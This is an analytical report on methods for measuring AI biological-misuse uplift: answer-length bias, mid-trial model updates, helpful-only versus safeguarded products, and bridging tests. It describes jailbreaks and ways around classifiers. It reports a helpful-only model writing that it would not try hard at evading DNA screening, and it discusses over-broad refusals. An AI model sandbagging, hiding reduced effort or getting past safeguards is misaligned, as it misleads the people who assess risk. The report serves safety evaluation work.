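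Results for earlier models make this explanation plausible. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the best score in five attempts on this task fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while scores on a multiple-choice virology test, where longer answers get no extra credit, rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on the long task. A gap of 0.04 or 0.05 between two models may therefore come from style or ordinary variation. Faults in the test can also change scores. While preparing the tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a few failed tool calls had slightly affected Opus 4.8's results, and it published corrected scores.

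OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of detail and estimated that 500 extra characters added about three points out of 100. It then adjusted every score to a standard length of 2,000 characters.

| HealthBench | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
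|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

The newer model gains only 1.2 points on the raw score but 3.6 once the score is adjusted for answer length, so its shorter answers had hidden two-thirds of the improvement. This correction applies only to HealthBench. Anthropic has not published one for its virology task, so it is unknown how much of Mythos 5's lower score comes from length.

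It is less clear whether shorter answers would also affect a person using the model. An experienced biologist can notice a missing step in a short protocol and ask about it. The automated test measures what the model writes unprompted, so it would exaggerate the loss for that user. A novice may not realize that anything is missing. Anthropic's red teamers found that Mythos 5's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, which suggests that a terse style could hinder the less trained people CB-1 describes. But terseness would be weak protection, since a user could ask for more detail in every answer.

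OpenAI warns that unnecessary length can also make an answer less useful to patients and doctors. In a timed trial, participants might waste hours on details they do not need. But if they copy the model's text into their plans, graders may give them more points for the extra detail, as may have happened with the longer answers in OpenAI's GPT-4 study. A human trial therefore does not completely avoid the problem of style. Researchers could measure the effect of style by instructing the same model to be brief for one group and thorough for another.

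### Updates during a trial

A developer may also update a model while participants are still using it, without telling the researchers. A drug company, by contrast, can give every patient the same pill throughout a trial. Intervention fidelity means that participants received the same, specified model from start to finish.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about this and other problems in July and August 2025. All had run or were running an uplift study. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, and half the studies had more than 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems from the interviews and classed only intervention fidelity as specific to language models. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mainly reflect the experience of outside researchers, who depend on someone else's model.

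One interviewee had planned a study around a public model that could run code and install programming tools. The model then began to refuse more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee warned that researchers who don't know about such an update during a three-month study end up "comparing apples and oranges".

How much an update during a trial distorts the results depends on who receives it. In a hypothetical trial, 20% of participants succeed without a model, 30% with the original version and 50% with an updated one. If half of the model arm gets the update, the measured uplift will average 20 points, although the original version provides 10 points and the updated one 30. If that half consists of novices who joined later, the model will also appear to help novices three times as much as experts. Paskov and colleagues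 count this as a threat to a trial's internal validity, because the participants have not all received the same treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4 study had a similar problem by design, since its students and experts used different versions.

If everyone in the model arm gets an update during the trial on the same day, the comparison with the control arm can remain fair, but the trial measures the effect of using one version for some weeks and then another. That may be what an employer wants to know before paying for a chatbot that changes every few months. It is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model. The risk of an update also grows with the length of the study, so it is small in a three-day planning trial and much larger in an eight-week laboratory trial.

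Using an ordinary commercial product makes the problem worse, because one product may contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses a model for each question. OpenAI continuously trains this router on users' behavior. When people reached their usage limit, a smaller model took over. In a trial, the most active participants would reach this limit first and could end up with the weakest help. Classifiers can cause a similar switch. For example, Fable 5 may pass a sensitive biology question to an older Opus model.

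Different versions of a model can also share a name. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its Codex programming tool. Two trial participants could therefore have used different models called GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also warns that scores for released models may differ slightly from those published earlier, because OpenAI keeps updating the models.

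### Frozen versions and their cost

The remedy is to freeze the model for the whole trial, which Paskov and colleagues list among several possible solutions without advocating any of them. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version and give version numbers to both the model and its settings, because the system prompt, tools and filters could still change if only the model were frozen. Researchers would not need a copy of the model, because the developer could let them use it through a secure system. A developer running its own pre-release trial can easily freeze the model, but outside researchers need the developer's cooperation.

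If researchers cannot get a frozen version, they can at least record which version each participant used and when. The conversation logs may then show when refusals became more common or a tool stopped working. These records can help researchers interpret the results, but they cannot make a comparison between novices and experts fair if each group used a different version.

Even if a model is kept frozen throughout a trial, it becomes outdated while the researchers work. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow by about 30% during an eight-week trial, and further while the results were being graded. AI may be improving faster at hacking than at biology, and the estimate describes successive models, not checkpoints of one model. But biology results also take time to appear.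 The Boston laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

Repeating the trial on the final model would not by itself measure the effect of further training, because the second trial needs new participants and people may have become better at using AI by then. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that even the same people would perform differently six months later. The developer can separate the effect of training from changes in the participants by keeping the old checkpoint and randomly assigning the new participants to either that checkpoint or the final model. Anthropic used a similar design when it included a group with Opus 4.6 in its trial of Mythos Preview, although it compared two different models.

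## What does a trial without safeguards show about a product that has them?

Misuse trials often test a helpful-only model, which also differs from the deployed product in lacking safeguards. A trial without safeguards estimates how much the model would help an attacker if every safeguard failed. It cannot show how often safeguards fail, or how much help people get from the product when the safeguards work.

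### Three kinds of user

How much a model helps people do harm depends on the user, and developers need to know about three kinds of user to make different decisions.

| User | What to test | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has got past every safeguard | The model without safeguards | How strong the safeguards and the protection against theft must be, and who may have an unrestricted version |
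| An ordinary user | The product, with people who accept its refusals | How much harm to expect from casual misuse, and whether the safeguards block too much |
| A determined user who tries to get around refusals | The product, with people who work at getting past its safeguards | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |

In the invented example from the first section, the final model gave 28 points of uplift without safeguards and 5 points with them. Suppose a determined user has a one-in-four chance of getting past the safeguards, and otherwise gets the same help as everyone else. That user's average uplift is 0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 5, or 10.75 points. In general:

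*Uplift for a determined user = p × uplift without safeguards + (1 − p) × uplift with working safeguards*

Here p is the chance of getting past the safeguards. If p is close to 1, a helpful-only trial describes the product almost exactly. If p is close to 0, even an alarming trial result has little bearing on what the product does today.

The formula treats getting past the safeguards as a single event, but a long project needs many answers. If a user needs ten answers that the safeguards should block, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten is about 11%. The answers may not be independent, though, because someone who finds a technique that always works can get the tenth answer as easily as the first. Developers call such techniques jailbreaks, and they worry most about "universal" ones, which work on a wide range of requests.

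Tests of safeguards give some idea of p. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps data on all use of its most capable models for 30 days. A volunteer in a trial has nothing to fear from this monitoring, so even a trial of the product with its safeguards on would leave out part of what deters a real attacker.

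Safeguard tests do not measure uplift, however. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red teaming usually ends when the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a person could use it. They propose experiments in which people use the same interface as customers, and define harmful uplift as the advantage a "determined user" gains. Measuring that advantage through the customer interface requires participants who keep trying after a refusal. If they give up at the first one, the result describes an ordinary user. None of the trials described so far set out to study determined users, although some students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study spent time trying to get around refusals.

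Anthropic assesses what a model can do separately from how much risk it poses. It treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but rates the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low, though not negligible, because of the protections around the model. It also rates the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. A trial without safeguards provides direct evidence about the model's capabilities, but the risk also depends on how well the safeguards work and who might try to defeat them.

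### Why developers remove the safeguards

Refusals can make it impossible to measure a model's knowledge. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. On the few it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 did on nearly the whole test. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would make Opus 4 appear to have almost no knowledge of the subject, while ignoring them would make it look like the better model, although the questions it answered may have been easier.

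If a model answers 40% of all questions correctly and refuses another 50%, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The width of this range equals the refusal rate, so we learn very little about the ability of a model that refuses nine questions in ten. In a human trial, refusals also use up participants' time, and some participants are more persistent than others, which adds differences unrelated to the model's ability.

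Safeguards can also fail after release. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* attributes this to Amazon's discovery of a way around the cybersecurity protections. A developer that had tested only the protected product would not know how much such a failure could matter.

Theft is a more lasting problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Classifiers run as separate programs, so a thief could run the model without them. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority. Researchers would learn nothing about this risk from a trial of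 the protected product.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, an outside assessor, tested GPT-5.5 with only some of its safeguards removed. It had access to two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The filters that screen biological content were off, but the model kept the refusals it had learned in training. SecureBio ran a set of automated tests, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the checkpoints. The assessment had no control arm, so it could not measure uplift.

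The refusals had little effect on scores in tests of knowledge. On four sets of questions, the newer checkpoint scored between 52% and 65%, higher than every human expert who had taken them except one, who had answered only two questions. It refused no questions on two sets, 0.1% on another and 4.9% on the hardest. By the calculation above, refusals could have lowered its score on any set by at most about five percentage points.

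They mattered much more when the model had to use software tools to work through a task. The newer checkpoint wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one task. In a series of nine protein-design tasks, it refused most tasks so often that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the remaining attempts. Those attempts suggested that GPT-5.5 was about as good as other leading models, but they were a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

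Counting refusals did not show how much help the model withheld. After declining a request, the checkpoint often suggested a safer alternative and kept working, which sometimes produced part or all of what the original task had asked for. On one task it stated a refusal in every attempt and still earned points. A person who reads past the refusal may therefore get a good deal of help that someone who stops there would miss. A human trial would capture this difference, but refusal rates do not.

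Because the filters were off, SecureBio also could not judge how well the released product would refuse. SecureBio has a set of 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful ones than its predecessor GPT-5.4, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with the filters on. The difference could come from the model, the filters or both.

The biologists found that, in conversation, the checkpoints usually steered dangerous questions towards general concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit uplift for novices but might still help experienced people, who can work out the details themselves. This expert judgment is plausible, but nobody measured the effect on either group. The refusals did not always hold, and SecureBio did not systematically test them against determined users.

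The assessment therefore gives good evidence of GPT-5.5's knowledge but does not fully cover any of the three users in the table. The refusals obscured what the model could do for someone who had got past them, the tested model lacked the product's filters, and nobody made a sustained effort to defeat its safeguards. A trial with the same mixture of safeguards would have the same problem even with a control arm and hundreds of participants.

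### Is a helpful-only result an upper bound?

Safeguards can only take help away, so a helpful-only trial should show the most help the product could give anyone, provided two conditions hold. The trial version must match the final model in everything but its refusals, and the participants must use it as well as any attacker could. Neither condition is certain for Anthropic's recent models.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still showed some reluctance. Anthropic checked 2,440 records of automated tests, 1,700 from the helpful-only version working on tasks about known biological weapons and the rest from tests of AI research and hacking. Mythos Preview scored every record for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort, and a researcher then checked the nine that scored above a low cutoff. In six of them, the helpful-only model's reasoning raised the option of refusing but settled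 on doing the task properly. In two others, both about evading the screening of DNA orders, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try very hard at the evasion. In the ninth, which was harmless, the model declined to cheat on a programming test.

Eight records out of 1,700 is fewer than one in 200. Anthropic gives three reasons why this reluctance probably had little effect on its conclusions.

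The model's doubts did not seem to turn into refusals or noticeably worse work. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could catch reluctance only if it left a trace in the record. Even in the two cases where the model said it would hold back, Anthropic could not tell whether its answers were any worse than usual. The sample also contained only automated tests, whereas people in the uplift trial worked with the model over long conversations, which gave it more opportunities to hesitate.

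Anthropic also found that the helpful-only model readily pointed out the limits of its own work, so the company expects that expert red teamers would have noticed and overcome any hesitation. This argument is good for experts but weaker for novices, who may not recognize a half-hearted answer. If novices copy such an answer into their plans, the trial will understate how much the model can help them.

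The strongest reason is that much of the important evidence did not depend on the helpful-only version. Anthropic used the final model for the crop-protection exercise and the automated tests on novel weapons, which largely protects the CB-2 judgment for Mythos 5. This doesn't strengthen the evidence on known weapons, but Anthropic had already assumed the worse case there.

Anthropic also compared the general behavior of the two versions, using another AI model to conduct about 1,450 investigations of each. They behaved similarly in most respects. One of the largest differences was that the helpful-only version often acknowledged that an AI should not assist with something harmful and then assisted anyway, so it would still be useful to a trial participant.

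Mythos 5.1 raises a more serious difficulty, because Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version its red teamers used had worse flaws than the final model. The red teamers complained about overly optimistic plans, calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic saw some of these flaws in the final model too. It writes that the suspected difference "modestly" reduces its confidence and that it is working on a remedy.

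The direction of this error matters because Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 on the basis of weaknesses like these, including poor judgment, poor calibration and a lack of new ideas. If removing the refusals made these weaknesses worse, the red teaming made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic responds that similar weaknesses are easy to find in the final model, but this doesn't show that they are equally severe there, and their severity determines whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. It is also unclear which snapshot Anthropic tested. In its summary of the results, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but a few pages later it lists an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the red teaming and several other tests.

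A model might reason worse after losing its refusals because further training can damage other skills, as McCaslin and colleagues warned. A model trained never to refuse a harmful request may also become less willing to object to a bad plan, since both involve disagreeing with the user. The evidence for this is mixed, because the Anthropic fellows who tried to design an agent with Mythos 5.1 reported that it objected to weak ideas.

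Even with a perfect helpful-only version, a trial gives an upper bound only for the way participants used the model. Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could reduce some of the faults people found in Mythos 5, such as invented citations and requirements dropped during long sessions. An attacker who solves these problems after release would get more from the model than the trial participants did. Anthropic found that better prompting helped with some of Mythos 5.1's failures, but that the gaps in knowledge and original thinking remained despite persistent effort.

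A trial can also overstate the danger. Anthropic selects tasks that bring out a model's abilities, gives participants good tools and often pairs them with people who know how to use AI well. It has found that performance falls quickly when users guide the model poorly, and that results on well-defined tasks tend to overstate how useful the model is in real work. An earlier checkpoint may also be more capable than the released model. According to Mowshowitz, the research group METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

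A helpful-only result can therefore be too high or too low. If the result is well below a threshold, modest damage to the model from removing its refusals is unlikely to change the decision. If the model is near the threshold, as Anthropic considers Mythos 5 to be, the same damage could change which side it appears to be on.

### One model, several products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a single trial has to inform the release of both. Anthropic planned two forms of Mythos 5: one for organizations that defend critical software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and one for approved biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

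For Fable 5, a helpful-only biology trial shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. For the version offered to approved biologists, the trial is much closer to normal use, because that version is protected mainly by Anthropic's decision about whom to approve. The danger there is that a malicious person passes the vetting or takes over an approved account, a risk that an uplift trial cannot measure. Approved biologists are also experts, so a trial with novices would be a poor guide to what a dishonest biologist could do with the model, though it would suit a product open to everyone.

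Fable 5's safeguards can also pass a request to another model instead of blocking it. Besides the classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons requests, Fable 5 has a broader set covering biology and chemistry. When a request triggers one of the broader classifiers in Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers and the user sees a notice. For companies that connect their own software to Fable 5, the request is blocked by default, but they can choose to have an Opus model answer. Whether a user gets an answer from Fable 5, from another model or not at all therefore depends on the subject of the question and where they ask it.

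When the safeguards send a Fable 5 request to the Opus model instead, their effect is the difference in uplift between the two models. If Fable 5 would give a user 28 points of uplift on some task and the Opus model gives 20, the safeguards remove only 8 points. The closest human evidence on what a blocked user still gets may therefore come from people using an older model, such as the group that used Opus 4.6 in the Mythos Preview trial.

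On some tests the gap between the models is small or absent. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. It scored 0.47 on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 in this role, and it scored 0.59 on the same test. When Anthropic later updated the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic considered neither difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 meaningful. For questions of this kind, users lose practically nothing when they are passed to Opus 5. The switch should matter more for long research tasks at the limit of what is known.

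The safeguards have also changed several times since the release of Fable 5.

| Date (2026) | Product | Biology requests that Fable does not answer itself | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Most | Opus 4.8 |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer, but still virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer than with Fable 5.1, but still most biology research | Opus 5 |

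The June safeguards were very broad. When a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier allows, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The November figure comes from early testing of Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers the newer safeguards as robust as those they replaced.

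An 85% drop in blocked requests does not show how much the product's safety changed, because a few important answers could matter more than thousands of harmless ones. If nearly all the newly permitted questions concern symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, uplift for an attacker may hardly change. A June trial of the protected Fable 5 would have described a product that Anthropic replaced in August. A helpful-only trial would not have become outdated in this way, because the underlying model stayed the same.

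Companies that test AI models have already had to choose between measuring the model and measuring the product. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in its general index to Opus 4.8, and it included those answers in a blended score. Vals AI published one set of scores with the Opus answers and another that counted every handover as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also saw Fable 5 decline almost 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Researchers who run an uplift trial on Fable face the same choice. They can include the Opus answers to measure what a user of the app gets, or leave them out to measure what Fable itself contributes.

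They can make that choice only if they know which model answered. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers on advanced AI development less useful without telling the user. After strong criticism, it switched within days to a visible handover. If it had applied hidden restrictions to biology, participants in an outside trial might have received deliberately weakened answers, and the researchers could have mistaken a safeguard for a limit of the model.

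Public statements about uplift can also blur the difference between the model and the product. When Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards in August, it said its assessments had found that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. In June it had attributed significant uplift to Mythos 5 without safeguards. Both statements can be true of the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, but a reader who knows only the name Fable 5 could easily take the August statement as a finding about the product with safeguards, which Anthropic's uplift trials did not test.

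## Can automated tests carry a trial's result over to the final model?

A developer rarely has time to repeat a human trial on the final model, but it can run automated tests on both the final model and the checkpoint that participants used. If the two score alike, the developer can argue that people would have done about equally well with either, so the trial's result also applies to the final model. This bridging comparison addresses the effect of further training, but not of safeguards.

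Makers of generic drugs use a similar argument. They don't have to repeat the original drug's trials if they show that their copy reaches the same level in the blood, because the drug acts through the blood. For a language model, the argument requires tests on which a better model would still score higher, the same safeguards setting for the checkpoint and the final model, and a stable relation between a model's test score and how much it helps people.

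### What Anthropic has written about its trial checkpoints

Anthropic usually makes the argument in a sentence or two of a system card, and its claims have become weaker.

| Model | Basis for comparing the two versions | Claim about the trial checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Automated tests | It "performed equivalently" to the released model |
| Mythos Preview | Automated tests | It had "comparable risk-relevant capabilities" |
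| Mythos 5 | No direct comparison | Anthropic expected "broadly similar" capabilities |

For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, as for Opus 4.6, Anthropic published only the highest score from any snapshot on each automated test, so readers can't make the comparison that the argument depends on. For example, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview a score of 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Readers can't tell whether the trial checkpoint, the final model or another snapshot achieved this score, or how much lower the others scored.

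Anthropic also used automated tests to help choose the snapshot for the Mythos Preview trial. If Anthropic favored a snapshot with high scores, some of that snapshot's lead was probably luck, and the same scores would make the snapshot look closer to the final model than it was. Running the tests again after choosing the snapshot would remove this bias.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the automated tests for known weapons on the trial checkpoint and those for novel weapons on the final model. It still calls the trial checkpoint "representative" in one passage.

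The tests on novel weapons would have been convenient for comparing the trial checkpoint with the final model, because they did not trigger refusals. In one, the model studies a small set of measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better sequences. Each model made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use. Running this test on the trial checkpoint as well would have required more computing time but no new participants.

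Anthropic's later suspicion about the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 shows the risk of assuming that two versions of a model are similar. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which extends the bridging argument from two versions of one model to two different models. Applying the Mythos 5.1 red teaming to Opus 5.5 requires assuming both that the helpful-only version resembled the final Mythos 5.1 and that the final Mythos 5.1 resembled Opus 5.5. Errors in these two assumptions could add up.

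### When a test no longer separates models

A test is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that two versions will score alike even if one is much more capable. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because some tests contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. McCaslin and colleagues mention several biology tests on which scores have leveled off early, perhaps for this reason.

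Anthropic's Mythos Preview assessment excluded any chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It kept three automated tests for known biological weapons. Two of them, the long virology tasks (which Anthropic counts as one test) and the VCT, give each model a simple score.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
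| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| VCT | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On the second long task, four models released over about seven months all scored between 0.91 and 0.94. Two checkpoints of one model would almost certainly get similar scores, so a match would be weak evidence that they are equally capable. The VCT is more useful for bridging because its scores are further from the ceiling. All four models scored more than twice the experts' VCT average of 0.22, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, though their scores still can.

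A test can also be too hard to separate models. In the third test that Anthropic kept, models try to design DNA that works and also gets past the screening of DNA orders. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, every model could do one or the other, but none could do both. Mythos Preview later did worse than Opus 4.6 on this test, although people using Mythos Preview wrote better virology protocols than people using Opus 4.6. A developer that relied on this test alone would have wrongly predicted that Mythos Preview would help people less than Opus 4.6.

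Developers can sometimes make an old test useful again by scoring it differently. For Mythos 5, Anthropic added two measures to the RNA test because they showed the differences between recent models more clearly than the old measures did.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 show that similar test scores can be misleading. Mythos 5 scored no better than Mythos Preview in the table above, and may have done slightly worse, but a panel from Deloitte found it more capable overall, with more realistic plans and better criticism of its own work. Other experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and Anthropic considered it much closer to the CB-2 threshold. These are expert judgments, and nobody ran the same controlled trial on both models, so they do not prove that Mythos 5 helps people more. But if Mythos Preview had been an early checkpoint of Mythos 5, anyone using these tests to carry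 its trial result over to the final model would have missed every improvement the experts noticed.

### How close is close enough?

Two versions can also get the same score by chance. Suppose each answers 300 questions and gets 57% right. If their results are independent, the true difference between them could be about 8 percentage points in either direction (a 95% confidence interval). Comparing the answers question by question narrows this range, because both versions get many of the same questions right or wrong. If their results differ on 60 questions, with one version right and the other wrong on each, the range shrinks to about 5 points in either direction.

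A small test would rarely find a significant difference even between quite different models, so finding none is a poor reason to call two versions equivalent. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap between the versions would matter, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

Refusals add uncertainty when the two versions have different safeguard settings. If a helpful-only checkpoint scores 57%, while the final model scores 55% and refuses 4% of the questions, the final model could be anywhere from two points worse to two points better, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have answered correctly.

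The developer can avoid this problem by testing with harmless questions that neither version refuses, or by making a helpful-only version of the final model. If the developer removes refusals from both versions in the same way, any damage to other skills may be similar and largely cancel out in the comparison.

### Do higher scores mean more help?

Even a precise comparison of test scores measures only the models, so to conclude that human uplift is the same, the developer must also assume that models with equal scores help people equally. Two studies of novices, both using models from around mid-2025, show that test scores and uplift can be only loosely related.

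Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people the kind of tests that developers normally give to models, including the VCT. Ten participants had no science background. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did one long task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

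Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%.

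The uplift was large, but models working alone often did better still.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (skills for biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% |

Novices using models scored as high as the models alone on the pathogen test, but only about half as high on the molecular biology test. If a final model gained ten points on one of these tests, its users might gain ten points, five, or some other amount.

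On Humanity's Last Exam, people working with models did much better than the models alone, whose best score was 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human interaction is especially valuable for open-ended problems. But a few participants found that the questions were online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. Some of the advantage may have come from finding the questions online.

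The way participants used the models helps explain why they often scored below them. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better, so some novices probably overruled correct answers. The relation between a model's test scores and the performance of people using it is therefore likely to change as people learn when to trust the model.

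The uplift a trial measures also depends on what the control group has, and a model's own score does not show how much of its help people could get elsewhere. In one long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

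Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication that safeguards were hard to get around. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, which weakens this evidence. The study is also smaller than you might expect from its eight sets of tests, because the same ten people did most of the written and multiple-choice work.

The Boston laboratory trial, run by the research organization Active Site, produced a very different result with models of the same generation. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on biology tests, including the VCT. When planning the trial, they assumed 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so people who knew the models' strengths had greatly overestimated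 what novices would achieve with them.

The trial makes a very large benefit from the models in the laboratory unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People in the model arm also got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. By combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

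The conversation logs may explain why good test scores did not lead to more success. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows laboratory technique better than text.

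Participants also gained access to new models during the trial, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. The trial measured the effect of a changing set of models, so no bridging comparison could link its result to any single model.

A developer could fairly reply that a bridging comparison requires much less than predicting laboratory success from a test score, because the people and the task stay the same and only the checkpoint changes. If the two versions have the same strengths and weaknesses, the VCT can exaggerate both versions' abilities equally without affecting the comparison. This is the best case for a bridging comparison, and it is plausible when the later training was brief and narrow.

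But the two versions can score the same on a test and still differ in ways that affect people more. One may explain things more clearly to a novice, object more readily to a bad plan or keep track of a longer conversation. Multiple-choice questions measure these qualities poorly. Scores can also differ when the help people get does not. The VCT includes images, but many people in the Boston trial never showed the models a picture, so a checkpoint that was better at reading images would have scored higher without directly helping them. The most informative bridging tests would therefore resemble the trial's own task and include long conversations with realistic users.

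### A worked example

Anthropic's virology protocol trials give a very rough estimate of how a test score relates to human performance. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the VCT score rose from 0.483 to 0.574, while the average number of critical failures in people's protocols fell from 6.6 to 4.3. That is 2.3 fewer failures for a gain of 0.091, or about 0.5 fewer for each 0.02.

If the final Mythos Preview scored 0.02 higher than the checkpoint used in the trial, a straight line through the two results would predict about 3.8 failures for people using the final model instead of 4.3. But a straight line fits any two points, so the fit does not show that the relation is real.

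Opus 4.5 provides a third point. It scored 0.477 on the VCT, so the line predicts about 6.7 critical failures. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card gives the actual average as 5.6 and its Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8, so the line is off by about one failure either way. With the 5.6 figure, the estimate for the hypothetical final model varies widely depending on which pair of models defines the line.

| Pair used to draw the line | Change in failures for each 0.02 on the VCT | Prediction for the final model |
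|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 0.5 fewer | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | 0.3 fewer | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 3.4 more | 7.7 |

The last line is absurd, since it implies that better virology knowledge makes a model much less helpful. It comes from dividing a difference of one failure by a tiny difference in test scores. The extra day the Opus 4.5 group had may also have contributed.

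Such conditions can affect how much better one model appears than another. In an earlier comparison, people using Opus 4 scored 0.498 on the virology rubric, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, about a third more. But the Opus 4.5 trial allowed four days instead of two, and its control arm also did better. Relative to each trial's own control arm, the uplift rose only from 1.82 times to 1.97 times. The VCT scores in the example may also come from different checkpoints than the ones people used.

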